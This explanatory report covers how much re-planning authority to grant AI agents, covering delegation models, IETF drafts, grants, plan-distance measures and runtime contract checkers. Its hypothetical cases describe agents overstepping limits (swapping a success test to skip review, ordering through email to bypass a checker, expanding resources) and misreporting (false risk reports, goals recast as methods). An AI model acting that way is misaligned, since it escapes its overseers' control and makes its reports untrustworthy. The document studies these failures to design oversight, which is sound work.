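The objection can also be about responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, when they acted, to respond to the reasons against what they did. On that view, the company would have nothing to answer for if B's collapse was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by Kiener, who distinguishes that opportunity from an earlier chance to take precautions against a type of harm. The company had that earlier chance when it chose a fallback and set its conditions, so it still owes an explanation to the employees left without laptops, though it may not deserve any blame. This reply seems right to me about who must answer for the order, but it doesn't show that the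 order was wise.

Asking on Thursday has a similar weakness. The manager would learn of B's troubles only by looking for them, and someone who has already answered dozens of requests that week may not look. So the choice between advance approval and asking depends on how much is likely to change in the meantime and how carefully the person will review the request.

### What delegation costs in a simple model

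Economists have a standard model of this choice. Bengt Holmström set out the general problem of how much freedom to give a better-informed agent, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano later analysed the version used here. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows θ and the principal doesn't. The agent always prefers a somewhat higher action, θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and θ.

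For the laptops, the action is the amount spent on replacements. Suppose the right amount is between 1,600,000 and 2,100,000 yen, depending on stock and specifications that the orchestrator will discover. Because it gives too much weight to finishing on time, the orchestrator would always spend 100,000 yen more than it should. That is a fifth of the 500,000-yen range, so *b* = 0.2.

With full freedom, the orchestrator is always off by *b*, and the loss is *b*² = 0.040. If the company instead fixes one amount in advance, the best choice is the midpoint, 1,850,000 yen. The expected loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083, so with this bias a fixed amount is worse than full freedom.

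The best rule lets the orchestrator choose freely up to a cap *c*. It spends θ + *b* when that is below the cap, and *c* otherwise. The expected loss is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

As the cap rises, this loss changes at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. At that point the cap is right on average in the cases where it binds. Here that cap is 0.8, or 2,000,000 yen, the same limit the company put on supplier B. With this cap, the formula gives a loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.029.

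| Rule | Expected loss | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed amount | 0.083 | 144,000 yen |
| Full freedom | 0.040 | 100,000 yen |
| Freedom up to the cap | 0.029 | 86,000 yen |

If the person asked is always right, asking every time eliminates error, leaving only the cost of the request. Asking therefore beats the cap only if each request costs less than 0.029, which is as bad as an error of about 86,000 yen. A few minutes of the manager's time will usually cost less than that for a single large order, but often not for an agent that asks hundreds of times a day about small matters.

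Asking is less useful when the manager is too fatigued to read every request. Suppose the manager approves a share *r* of requests unread, giving the orchestrator its preferred amount each time. The expected loss from asking is then 0.04*r* plus the cost of the request. If the manager approves half the requests unread, asking is worthwhile only when a request costs less than about 0.009. If the share is above 73%, the cap is better even when asking costs nothing. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, although missing a rare danger is different from approving a slightly overpriced order.

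The model omits much of what makes the real decision hard. It assumes the company knows the size and direction of the orchestrator's bias. A spending cap does little against an orchestrator that makes unpredictable mistakes, or one that pays a reasonable price to a fraudulent seller. Baum and colleagues warn that the economic theory of delegation assumes the agent has its own interests, which incentives can align. For AI, they would instead assume misalignment and drift in the agent's behaviour, and neither of these has to be a constant *b*.

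The orchestrator in the model also knows the right amount, and supplier A really has failed to deliver. All errors are mistakes of degree, and none causes harm that money can't repair, such as a leaked home address. Because there is only one decision, the manager's attention can't change with experience. *Who Should Do What?* addresses this last gap with a model in which reviewing takes effort and reviewers adjust that effort to the AI's accuracy.

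The comparison also omits an obvious compromise, in which the orchestrator acts freely below the cap and asks a person only before exceeding it.

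## What must a grant of re-planning authority say?

A grant is an explicit statement of what an agent may change in its plan without asking. The laptop company already has a rough one, which lets the orchestrator order from supplier B, for up to 2,000,000 yen, if supplier A cannot deliver. The grant leaves open who decides that A cannot deliver, whether the orchestrator may order from B more than once, and how long the permission lasts.

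### Permission to plan and permission to act

*Authority Management* (Tate, 1993) describes O-Plan2, a planning system at the University of Edinburgh in which one software agent assigned tasks, a second planned them and a third carried out the plans. The first agent used a simple menu to tell the others when to start. Tate proposed letting the user grant authority to plan and authority to execute separately, and each in part. Authority to plan would extend down to a stated level of detail, and authority to execute would cover stated phases of the operation. The planner would stop when it reached its authorised level, keep a list of the outstanding work and wait for authority to go further.

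Tate's example was the US military's procedure for evacuating civilians from a trouble zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issue a series of orders to a commander, though they can skip some of the earlier ones.

| Order | The commander may plan | The commander may execute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A concept plan | Nothing |
| Planning | A detailed plan | Nothing |
| Alert | A detailed plan | Mobilisation only |
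| Execute | A detailed plan | All phases |

The laptop company could divide authority in the same way. It could let the orchestrator work out a complete order with supplier C, including the price and delivery date, but not place it. If B then proved too expensive, the purchasing manager would receive a finished proposal and could answer sooner. The equivalent of an alert order would let the orchestrator ask B to hold 40 machines while A's delivery is in doubt.

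Tate points out, though, that planning can itself change the situation if others know about it. If the orchestrator asks C for an urgent quotation, C learns that the company is short of time and may charge more.

Tate illustrated the proposal with a fictional island but did not test it. Tate thought that an execution agent far from the planner would perform better if it could repair plans itself, but did not specify how much it should be free to repair. It is also unclear whether an execute order still covers a phase that the planner has rewritten after a failure.

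### Three levels of authority

The Agent Orchestration Protocol addresses that gap. Sato published version 02 on 4 September 2026, and it expires on 4 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It is still an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. Sato is affiliated with MyAuberge, a Japanese hotel company, and the draft describes a booking agent there as a reference implementation. The draft includes no test results, and there seems to be no independent implementation. The protocol is useful as a detailed list of what a grant might contain, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

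Every agent in Sato's scheme has one of three levels of re-planning authority: NONE, BOUNDED or AUTONOMOUS. The enforcement component, the separate software that holds the plan, sets the level when it creates the agent. The agent can't ask for a higher level during the task.

An agent whose re-planning authority is NONE may not change its plan. If it sees a problem, it reports that its sub-goal is at risk and waits for the agent above it to decide what to do.

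An agent with BOUNDED authority may replace a sub-goal with an alternative that someone declared in advance. Each declared alternative consists of an identifier, the sub-goal it may replace, the stored plan that replaces it, and the activation conditions. The agent's choice must match one of these entries exactly. Otherwise the agent must escalate, even if it is confident that another replacement would work just as well. The enforcement component also checks that the replacement falls within the agent's own permissions. Sato added this check in a revision because a declared fallback could otherwise have exceeded those permissions.

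An agent with AUTONOMOUS authority may write a new sub-goal, as long as it stays within its permissions and the original mandate. The agent has to pass two checks. The first determines whether it may try to replace the existing sub-goal, and the second examines the replacement.

When A cancels, an orchestrator with NONE could only report the cancellation. With BOUNDED authority, it could order from B. With AUTONOMOUS authority, it could also order from C, buy refurbished machines or lease, if the mandate covers these options. A mandate to "obtain 40 laptops for up to 2,000,000 yen" would cover all of them. Only the mandate limits an agent with AUTONOMOUS authority, so a company that writes a loose mandate allows almost unlimited re-planning, although it gets better records of what the agent does.

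A single level also applies to everything an agent does. If the company wanted to let the orchestrator rebook a courier freely but not choose a new supplier, it would have to give the two jobs to different agents or add a policy rule that blocks changes of supplier.

### What the agent declares before it starts

The levels depend on a declaration that the enforcement component accepts before work begins. A companion draft, *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), says the declaration must include the state the agent intends to reach, its confidence and its reasons. It must also include the conditions for success and any conditions that bar the agent from claiming success. The declaration can also include a Plan B with its own target, reasons, activation conditions and test of success. Nobody can edit the declaration once the enforcement component has recorded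 it, so changing any of these terms requires a new session.

The separate test for Plan B is useful because a fallback often has a slightly different goal from the original plan. Suppose Plan B could deliver 30 laptops by the deadline and ten a week later, and the company decided in advance to accept that. The orchestrator would fail the original test even if it followed Plan B perfectly. If the orchestrator could change the test on its own, it could also decide that 20 laptops were enough.

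Under the companion draft, a person normally has to start Plan B. The enforcement component declares a session stalled if, for example, it has refused five of the agent's requests in a row or no permitted route to the goal remains. It then blocks further actions and notifies the human principal, who can set a new goal, start Plan B, treat the stall as a full escalation or close the session. A setting that is off by default lets the enforcement component start Plan B itself in those two cases, but it must still notify the principal. With this setting on, the enforcement component can switch even an agent with no re-planning authority to a fallback.

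The orchestration draft lets an agent with BOUNDED authority switch more quickly. The agent can start a declared alternative after the policy check, and the enforcement component logs the event. Sato doesn't require anyone to be told at that moment. A company that adopted both drafts could therefore receive a message about one fallback and find another only in the log.

The replacement is usually what Sato calls a standing plan, which a person reviews and approves in advance and which many tasks can share. For example, an emergency agency might use the same evacuation routes for every earthquake. People then don't have to approve the same fallback repeatedly, but more time passes between their approval and the plan's use.

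The companion draft also restricts retries after a refusal. An agent that repeats a refused request must state what has changed since the last attempt, and the enforcement component rejects general explanations such as "retrying". If the agent gives the same explanation more than three times in a row, the component logs a suspicious pattern. These rules apply to actions that policy has blocked, so they would not stop an orchestrator from resubmitting an order after a supplier's website times out.

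### An evacuation in three tiers

Sato gives an example with three tiers of agents. After an earthquake, a human incident commander asks a master agent to evacuate three districts, allocate places in shelters and report every fifteen minutes. The master agent assigns each district to a district agent with BOUNDED authority. The agent for District 2 creates a simulation agent to work out evacuation routes and sets its authority to NONE. Each agent's permissions must be narrower than those of the agent that created it.

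At 14:22, the simulation agent finds that its results don't fit the live sensor readings, which weren't available when it received the task. It can't change the plan, create another agent to investigate or contact the master agent directly. It can only report a risk. The enforcement component marks the sub-goal as at risk and notifies the district agent.

The district agent's declaration contains a fallback for this sub-goal, a fixed set of routes computed in advance for use if road data are unavailable. The district agent starts it at 14:23, a minute after the problem appeared, without anyone asking the incident commander. Routing in District 2 finishes successfully under Plan B at 14:47, less than ten minutes after the other two districts.

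The reported problem differs from the declared condition, though Sato presents them as an exact match. The simulation agent reported that its results contradicted the sensors. The condition was that road data were unavailable, and nothing in the example shows that they were. The report and the condition did match in the introduction to Sato's first version, where the district agent reported missing road data and the master agent started the fallback.

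The discrepancy could be dangerous in a real evacuation. Suppose the sensors contradicted the simulation because a bridge had collapsed. Road data would then be available, and the fixed routes, computed before the earthquake, might send people towards the bridge.

Sato's own rules would have prevented this. One requires a policy check that a standing plan's activation conditions fit the risk that triggered it. With no matching fallback, the district agent would have had to pass the decision to the master agent. The master agent's Plan B wouldn't have applied either, because in the detailed version of the example it requires at least two districts to have lost their road data. The decision would then have gone to the incident commander, who could authorise a new sub-goal, end the mission or tell the agents to continue despite the risk.

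That would probably have taken longer than a minute, and delay also kills people in an evacuation. The agency could avoid some of that delay by declaring a second fallback for when sensors contradict the model. It should not let the district agent apply the first condition to a case it doesn't describe, because the agency approved the fixed routes for a different situation.

### The audit record

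An investigator would have trouble finding this mistake afterwards. Sato defines 14 kinds of event for the record, and the entry for starting a declared fallback must contain the mission, the sub-goal, the fallback, the conditions that were met and the time. In the evacuation example, the conditions field contains only "rc1", the label for missing road data. Sato doesn't require a field for evidence, so the entry looks complete even though nothing in the example supports it.

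The record is better evidence of who acted and when. The enforcement component writes and signs it, so an agent can't leave out an entry. The component also logs each time an orchestrator considers re-planning, even if the plan stays the same. After an escalation, it records which person decided and what they chose. The mission can't be marked as closed in the record if any assigned sub-agent's session record is missing.

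Sato has not decided how the enforcement component should record a declared fallback that replaces a sub-goal. The component could create a new version of the plan or keep the original and attach the change to it. Either could work, but implementations might differ, so an auditor comparing the approved plan with the executed one would first have to find out which method the system used.

### Tampering, false alarms and loops

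A fallback can sit in storage for months between approval and use, which gives an attacker time to alter it. In the laptop example, the attacker could replace supplier B's bank details with their own. The orchestrator would then pay the attacker while following what appears to be the approved fallback.

Sato calls this standing-plan hijack. To defend against it, the enforcement component computes a hash of the standing plan at approval. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the plan's text. When an agent tries to start the fallback, the component computes the hash again and refuses the request if the two strings differ. The standing plan must also be in the system's own controlled store, so a reference to an outside document fails.

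The hash guarantees only that the fallback is the one the principal approved. If the false bank details were there from the start and the manager approved the fallback without opening it, the hashes would still match. Sato recommends displaying the full content to the person who approves it, which helps only if that person reads it.

A false alarm is another way to misuse a grant. Four of the five signals that mark a sub-goal as at risk come from the enforcement component: a critical step is running late, the session has stalled, the agent has had too many policy refusals, or similar missions needed a person at this point. The fifth is a report from the sub-agent, which the enforcement component records without checking it. A faulty or compromised sub-agent could report a problem that doesn't exist and lead the orchestrator to change the plan.

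Sato's defence is that a report only prompts the orchestrator to consider a change, which then has to pass the same policy check as any other. So if the sub-agent that handles quotations falsely reports that A has cancelled, the orchestrator still can't order from B unless the activation condition holds. This protects the company only if something other than the report establishes that the condition holds, which raises the separate problem of whether anyone can trust an agent's account of a failure.

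The draft also sets no limit on how often a sub-agent may report the same risk or an orchestrator may reconsider the plan. An agent could stay within its authority at each step and still spend hours re-planning. Sato acknowledges this in version 02 and leaves the limits to each operator. The draft suggests a maximum number of sub-goals, a minimum interval between attempts to re-plan, and a cap on how fast an orchestrator may create new agents.

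*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another individual draft, proposes building such limits into the plan, as a signed graph with a finite number of actions. Each action can occur at most a set number of times, and every attempt uses up part of a shared budget. An action can also depend on a particular outcome of an earlier one. For example, the plan could allow a single order to supplier B, and only after the order to supplier A had ended in cancellation.

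### Should the company name the fallback in advance?

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) favours adaptive reassignment, in which the delegator moves work elsewhere as circumstances change. For the laptops, the orchestrator would compare the available suppliers' current prices and stock after A cancels. It could then avoid B if B had stopped delivering since the company approved it.

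The disadvantage is that the company might end up with a supplier it never considered and would have refused. A sensible compromise is to approve several suppliers in advance and let the orchestrator choose among them. Sato's BOUNDED level seems to allow this, since a declaration can list more than one alternative for the same sub-goal. The company would give up some flexibility, but a reviewer could still check the choice against a list a person had approved.

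The proposed Agent Operating System keeps the named fallback but rechecks it against current policy and the remaining budget before the fallback starts. This complements the hash, which reveals changes to the fallback but not to the company's circumstances. If the company had blacklisted B on Wednesday or spent most of its equipment budget elsewhere, the recheck would stop an order on Thursday.

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), another individual draft, would apply a similar test to every action an agent takes. The system would decide whether the action, with its exact details, is allowed at that moment, given the money already spent, the status of any approvals and whether someone has pressed a stop button.

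Such checks can use only information that someone has entered into the system, so they would miss failures that B's other customers had reported elsewhere.

### A grant for the laptop purchase

A fuller version of the company's grant might read as follows. The dates and details are invented.

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Replaceable step | Placing the order with A. The later steps stay the same. |
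| Fallback | Confirm B's quotation, then order 40 laptops of the same model from B and pay the bank account listed in this grant. |
| Activation condition | A has stated in writing that it cannot deliver 40 laptops by 31 May, and the purchasing system shows A's order as closed. |
| Limits | The total cost is at most 2,000,000 yen, including tax, delivery and any money A has not refunded. B can deliver by 31 May. B receives the office address but no employee data. |
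| Number of uses | One attempt, whether or not B confirms it. |
| Expiry | 17:00 on 15 May, or A's delivery if that comes first. |
| Person to notify | The purchasing manager, or the deputy if the manager is away, as soon as the order goes out. |
| Record | The purchasing system stores the grant, A's notice, the result of each check, the order and the time. The orchestrator cannot edit these entries. |

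If the grant doesn't name the step the orchestrator may replace, the orchestrator might apply the company's approval of B too widely. For example, B might also offer to install the software and hand out the laptops. The orchestrator could accept this as part of switching suppliers, even though the company approved B only to sell laptops.

A vague fallback causes a similar problem. "Use another supplier" would permit an order from C, or from a seller the orchestrator found that morning. The grant should also specify the laptop model, because a different one may not run the company's software. It should specify the bank account too, because an attacker could otherwise redirect the payment without changing anything the company had approved.

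Without an activation condition, the orchestrator could switch whenever B looked better. It might decide that A was replying too slowly and order from B while A's laptops were already on the way. The condition therefore requires both A's notice, which establishes that A won't deliver, and the closed order, which reduces the risk that the company has to pay both suppliers.

Spending limits need careful wording even when everyone agrees on the number. Suppose the company paid A a deposit of 180,000 yen and A has not returned it. B's price of 1,950,000 yen is under the 2,000,000 yen limit, but the deposit brings the total to 2,130,000 yen. If the grant gives only the figure, the orchestrator could reasonably go ahead and the manager could reasonably object. Under the wording in the table, the orchestrator has to ask first.

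Sato's entries for declared fallbacks have no separate field for money. Spending limits come from the mandate, the declared resources and the policy rules. In the draft's purchasing example, the mandate allows up to 5,000,000 yen, and a separate rule sends the choice to the finance officer if any quotation exceeds 2,000,000 yen. A company that forgot that rule might unknowingly approve its fallback at any price up to 5,000,000 yen.

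The number of uses matters most when the outcome of an attempt is uncertain. As with a retry, a lost confirmation could lead to two orders, totaling 3,900,000 yen. Limits on the amount might not prevent this, since each order is below 2,000,000 yen and both together would fit within a mandate like the one in Sato's example. The grant therefore counts attempts, much as Schrock charges each attempt to a budget. The orchestrator will sometimes have to ask a person about an order that never reached B, but this is a small inconvenience for a purchase of this size. A limit of one attempt would be unreasonable for something harmless, such as downloading a price list.

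Without an expiry date, the permission could still apply after the facts behind it have changed, such as B's prices, owners or financial health. The best date depends on how quickly such things change, and the date B's quotation expires is a natural choice. Sato's standing plans can have start and end dates, though the fallback entry that refers to one has no date of its own. A drawback of very short expiry periods is that the manager has to read more renewal requests.

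Notifying the manager differs from asking, because the orchestrator doesn't wait for an answer. If nobody tells the manager, they may hear of the cancellation from A and arrange a replacement themselves, unaware that the orchestrator has already ordered one. Prompt notice is more useful if B allows cancellations for a day or two, because the manager can still undo the order. A company that wants this cancellation period should negotiate it with B before approving the fallback.

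Without a record, a reviewer can't tell an approved switch to B from an unauthorised one. The grant requires A's actual notice because, as the evacuation example shows, a label such as "condition met" proves little. But the record should not copy more than necessary. Sato stores the full text of a declaration separately under access controls and puts only an identifier and a hash in the event log. The company could treat employees' addresses the same way.

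The grant also needs a default for everything it doesn't cover. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, warns that an agent with no set procedure for reaching the limit of its authority may exceed it. Here the default could require the orchestrator to ask the purchasing manager whenever any field fails, and let it prepare, but not order, other options while it waits.

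The company should also decide what happens if the manager doesn't reply. In Sato's companion draft on execution, a stalled session closes when the time limit passes. That rule would end the laptop purchase if the manager were on holiday. Passing the request to the deputy after a few hours would keep the decision with someone who has the authority to make it.

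## How far may the new plan depart from the approved one?

The grant for supplier B leaves the orchestrator little to decide. If the company wants fewer interruptions, it could let the orchestrator write its own replacement for a failed step, as Sato's AUTONOMOUS level does. The company would then need a way to limit how much the replacement may differ from the original, and plans can differ in several ways.

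| What changes | Laptop example | Why the company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Install the software in two batches | It probably wouldn't |
| Tools | Order through a web browser, not the purchasing system | The order bypasses the system's limits and records |
| Data | Give the seller employees' home addresses for direct delivery | An outsider now holds personal data |
| Counterparty | Order from C | The old dispute over an invoice |
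| Cost | Pay B 2,100,000 yen | The price is above the limit |
| Reversibility | Pay in advance with no right to cancel | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Goal | Close the task as soon as B confirms the order | The employees may never get their laptops |

One replacement can change several of these. A lease brings in a new counterparty, spreads the cost over a year and adds a duty to return the machines. An order from C may change only the counterparty, but the company might refuse that change even if it would accept the others.

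A change of goal is easy to miss because an agent can present it as a change of method. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the new plan could meet its own test for success and still fail the original plan's test. An orchestrator that stops when B confirms could meet its new test without any laptops arriving, so its goal has changed. If it buys from C and waits for the delivery, its goal is the same.

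### Counting the changed steps

Researchers in automated planning have a simple measure of how much a plan has changed. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared repair with planning again from scratch. They defined the distance between two plans as the number of actions that appear in only one of them. If *P* is the set of actions in the old plan and *Q* the set in the new one, the distance is

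|*P* ∖ *Q*| + |*Q* ∖ *P*|,

where *P* ∖ *Q* means the actions in *P* that are not in *Q*.

In the laptop plan, switching from A to B removes two actions (confirming A's quotation and ordering from A) and adds the same two for B, so the distance is 4.

Fox and colleagues found that repairing a plan kept it much closer to the original than replanning did. Tewari reports that in DriverLog-Time, a set of transport problems, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. Fox and colleagues argued that small changes are valuable because observers and cooperating agents rely on a predictable plan. A small change also leaves less for a person to review again. Tewari builds on this by penalizing each changed action.

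But the measure works badly as a limit on authority. Switching to C also has a distance of 4, and so does switching to a fraudulent seller. If the orchestrator splits "install the software" into 40 actions, one per laptop, the distance is 41, even though nobody at the company has any reason to care. Because *P* and *Q* are sets, a plan that places the same order twice is no further from the original than one that places it once, although some later versions of the measure count repeats.

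The measure also ignores the order of the actions. Patrón and Birch (2009) point out in *Plan proximity* that a plan to do A and then B has zero distance from a plan to do B and then A. The order matters if A is checking the payee's bank details and B is paying. They propose finding the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order, counting the actions in either plan that fall outside it, and dividing by the total number of actions in the two plans. For the swapped pair this gives 2/4, or 0.5. They combine the result with a count of the facts that would differ once each plan was complete.

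Adding the outcome helps, but every fact has the same weight, so "the seller has our employees' addresses" counts no more than "the boxes are on the second floor".

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) counts the facts that differ between the starting state and the final state, instead of comparing two plans. In its example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and two plans do this equally efficiently. One leaves the truck away from its base and changes six facts, while the other brings it back and changes four. The count is useful for detecting side effects that the goal doesn't mention, but it misses changes that are later undone. If an orchestrator turns off a virus scanner to install software and then turns it on again, the scanner adds nothing to the count. The paper also offers a faster approximation that counts changes along the way. This would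 include the scanner, but it can overcount, and in one example it gives 5 when the true figure is 3.

A new plan can also conflict with what other people have already arranged. Suppose a technician is coming on 20 May to install the software, but the new supplier delivers the laptops on 25 May. The new plan could list the same actions as the old one, but the technician would arrive to find no laptops. Tewari credits Talamadupula and colleagues with distinguishing re-planning that stays similar to the old plan from re-planning that respects such commitments.

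Small changes can also add up. If the company allowed any new plan within a distance of 4 from the current one, the orchestrator could change suppliers in one revision and the delivery and installation in the next, until little of the approved plan remained. Measuring the distance from the approved plan would prevent this, but it would still treat B and the fraudulent seller alike.

### Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result

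A company could instead check each action just before it happens, regardless of how much the plan has changed. The simplest check is a fixed list of permitted actions. Zhu and Wang (2026) use an example from software deployment to show why such a list fails, in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*.

Suppose an agent has to find out why a software release failed. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct live traffic to the selected version, but the task forbids sending live traffic to an unreviewed version. One agent takes the three actions in that order, which the task allows. Another agent changes the plan by replacing the original test of success with "production responds". It then skips the review and directs live traffic to the unreviewed version.

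The last request is the same in both cases, so the check can't use the list to distinguish them. Permitting the request lets live traffic reach unreviewed software, but refusing it also blocks the agent that did everything properly.

Zhu and Wang prove that, for some rules about sequences of actions, a check that considers only the current action and a fixed list cannot both block every forbidden sequence and permit every action that is safe alone. Suppose the company would accept 40 laptops from B or 40 from C, but not both. Each order is safe alone, so the check has to permit both, and the company ends up with 80 laptops.

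The result applies only to checks without a memory. Security researchers knew about this weakness by 1998, when they were already proposing access controls that take past actions into account. Some current products also use more than a list. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial system that decides on each action using the company's policy and a snapshot of the current state. If the snapshot included the order from B, a suitable policy could refuse the order from C.

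But even a check that accounts for every past action can act too late if it evaluates only the next one. Suppose the orchestrator plans to buy 20 laptops from B for 1,050,000 yen and then another 20 at the same price. The check permits the first order, which is well below the limit of 2,000,000 yen, but refuses the second, which would bring the total to 2,100,000 yen. The company now has 20 laptops and 950,000 yen left to spend, which isn't enough for the other 20 at that price. Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope, and a check on the next action doesn't evaluate the rest of the plan.

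### Checking everything the new plan could still do

Zhu and Wang propose checking a change of plan before the agent may act on it. The principal first approves a contract, written as structured data, that defines the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the available resources, the outstanding obligations and the test of success. When the agent wants to add, replace or delegate a sub-goal, it submits a structured description of the change and evidence that the change fits the contract. A checker outside the agent examines the evidence. The agent may also explain itself in ordinary language, but the explanation does not affect the result of the check.

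The central condition is

K_Δ ⊆ K_p ∩ t⁻¹L_C.

Here *t* is the sequence of actions taken so far, and the other symbols stand for sets of sequences:

- K_Δ contains everything the agent could still do under the changed plan.
- K_p contains everything it could still do under the parent goal, meaning the larger part of the task to which the change belongs.
- L_C contains every sequence the contract permits from the start of the task, and t⁻¹L_C contains the ways of continuing those sequences after *t*.

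The agent may adopt the new plan only if everything the plan could lead to was already open to the agent, given what it has done so far.

Suppose the contract permits the orchestrator to order laptops from A, record A's cancellation, then order from B and receive the laptops. Once the orchestrator has recorded the cancellation, it may only order from B and receive the laptops. A plan to order from B therefore passes, but a plan to order from "B, or C if C is cheaper" fails, even if the orchestrator would probably have chosen B, because K_Δ includes the order from C, which the contract doesn't permit.

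The parent goal adds a narrower limit. Even if the contract as a whole permits a change of supplier, a sub-agent responsible only for installing software can't use that permission to order laptops.

The checker also tests the resources, the obligations and the goal. A replacement plan can't restore resources that the agent has already used. If A still has the company's deposit of 180,000 yen, the new plan can use only what is left. The agent also can't drop an obligation by leaving it out of the new plan. If the contract requires the agent to notify the purchasing manager, that duty remains until the agent shows that it has done so, with a kind of evidence the contract recognises. Completing the new sub-goals must still satisfy the parent goal's test of success, which rules out "production responds" in the deployment example.

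The checker gives one of four verdicts. **Allow** makes the new plan active. **Deny** means the checker found a definite violation. **Indeterminate** means it couldn't decide, perhaps because information was missing or the plan was too large. **Reauthorize** means the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared its evidence, so the task stops until the checker reassesses the plan using current information.

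No blocking verdict automatically involves a person. After Deny, the agent can propose something else. Reauthorize can lead to a fresh check without anyone at the company noticing. After Indeterminate, Zhu and Wang suggest either giving the checker a more precise model or asking the principal for approval. Only the principal can change the contract, and doing so starts a new task.

After an Allow decision, the checker still confirms, immediately before each action with outside effects, that the action belongs to the active plan and that nothing relevant has changed.

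Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, no action that goes through the checker can take the task outside the permitted sequences or into a forbidden state. Their proof goes event by event, starting with the task inside the contract. A change of plan can only choose among continuations that the contract still permits. Each action then removes some of those continuations and adds none. The agent can therefore re-plan repeatedly and stay inside the contract, which a limit on the distance between successive plans can't guarantee.

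A separate theorem shows that if the agent properly closes the whole task, the contract's success conditions hold. But the agent may never close the task, since neither theorem guarantees that it will find a permitted plan.

### Four ways to replace the laptops

Suppose the company turns its grant for supplier B into a contract of this kind, the activation condition holds, and A has returned the deposit. The table compares Zhu and Wang's rule with a simple check that each order is placed with B and is below 2,000,000 yen.

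| Proposed move | Simple check on each order | Zhu and Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 laptops from B for 1,950,000 yen | Permits it | Allow |
| 40 laptops from B for 2,100,000 yen | Refuses it | Deny |
| Two orders from B, each for 20 laptops at 1,050,000 yen | Permits both | Deny, before the first order |
| 40 refurbished laptops of the same model from B for 1,500,000 yen | Permits it | Depends on the contract |

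All four moves have a plan distance of 4.

The grant's limit of one attempt would be enough reason to return Deny for the two smaller orders. Without that limit, the checker would still return Deny, because the plan would bring the total to 2,100,000 yen. The orchestrator can't avoid this by submitting only the first order, since 20 laptops don't meet the goal of 40. If it lists the other 20 as remaining work, the checker adds their cost.

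The grant requires the same model but doesn't require new machines, so a faithful contract would allow the refurbished laptops. Whoever wrote the grant may have assumed that everyone would take "laptops" to mean new ones. If the company adds a requirement that the laptops be new, the verdict becomes Deny. If B's order form has a field for the machines' condition that the checker doesn't recognise, the verdict should be Indeterminate. The worst case is that software translates the order into "40 laptops from B" and discards the condition before the checker receives it. The checker would then allow the purchase even if the contract required new machines.

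These verdicts are based on the theory, which can handle amounts of money. The software that Zhu and Wang tested lists resources by name, without quantities. It could check whether the orchestrator may use the equipment budget, but someone would have to express the yen limit another way, for example by making any total above 2,000,000 yen a forbidden state.

### How well did it work in tests?

Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same contract, starting point and tools, but the agent stayed within its task in one and drifted outside it in the other. Some of the drifting agents widened their access to resources, acted in the wrong order or relied on outdated evidence. Zhu and Wang based the general structure of half the pairs on tasks from four public benchmarks.

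The full mechanism completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped all 48 drifting ones, issuing 43 Deny verdicts and five Reauthorize verdicts. In 38 of the drifting cases, it blocked the change of plan before the agent had taken any action with outside effects. A fixed list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifting cases reach a forbidden state. A check on the final state detected the same 33, but only after they had reached it.

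The strongest comparison method had access to the rules about sequences, the complete history and everything in the proposed plan. It stopped 37 drifting cases and let through 11, none of which reached a forbidden state. Five of the 11 expanded the agent's resources, five used outdated evidence, and one combined several sub-goals without the required evidence about how they fit together.

Zhu and Wang didn't give the comparison method the information about resources, versions and combined sub-goals that it would have needed to catch the 11 cases it missed. The comparison identifies violations that a check on sequences alone will miss, but it doesn't show that the full mechanism would outperform another system with the same information.

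The perfect score has a similar limitation. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and defined the correct outcomes using the same kind of rules that the checker applies. No language model proposed any of the plans. The tests are good evidence that the software implements its rules, but they provide little evidence of how often a real agent would drift or how often the checker would block a sensible plan that its contract did not allow for.

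The time needed to check a change of plan is unlikely to be a problem for small plans. The median check took about 84 microseconds on a desktop-class Apple chip, not counting the time a model would need to write the plan.

### What the checker can't establish

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checker. If the orchestrator can also send email, it might agree by email to buy laptops from C, and the contract wouldn't stop it. The checker also relies on an accurate record of the current state. If someone enters a cancellation that never happened, an order from B will appear to be permitted. When a fact changes, the checker can block further actions but can't reverse a payment already made.

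The test software also limits plans to 64 sub-goals, with at most 256 possible sequences per sub-goal and 64 actions in each sequence. It returns Indeterminate for anything larger. Plans with several sub-agents can quickly exceed these limits. If two sub-agents each take five actions in a fixed order, and one's actions can fall anywhere between the other's, there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 possible sequences. With three such sub-agents there are 756,756. Requiring some actions to happen before others reduces the number, and Zhu and Wang suggest that larger systems use methods that don't list every sequence.

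Writing the contract may be harder than checking it. Zhu and Wang start with a structured contract that the principal has already approved, and don't address how to produce one from ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this translation the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning task descriptions into a formal language followed the language's rules 96.1% of the time, but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

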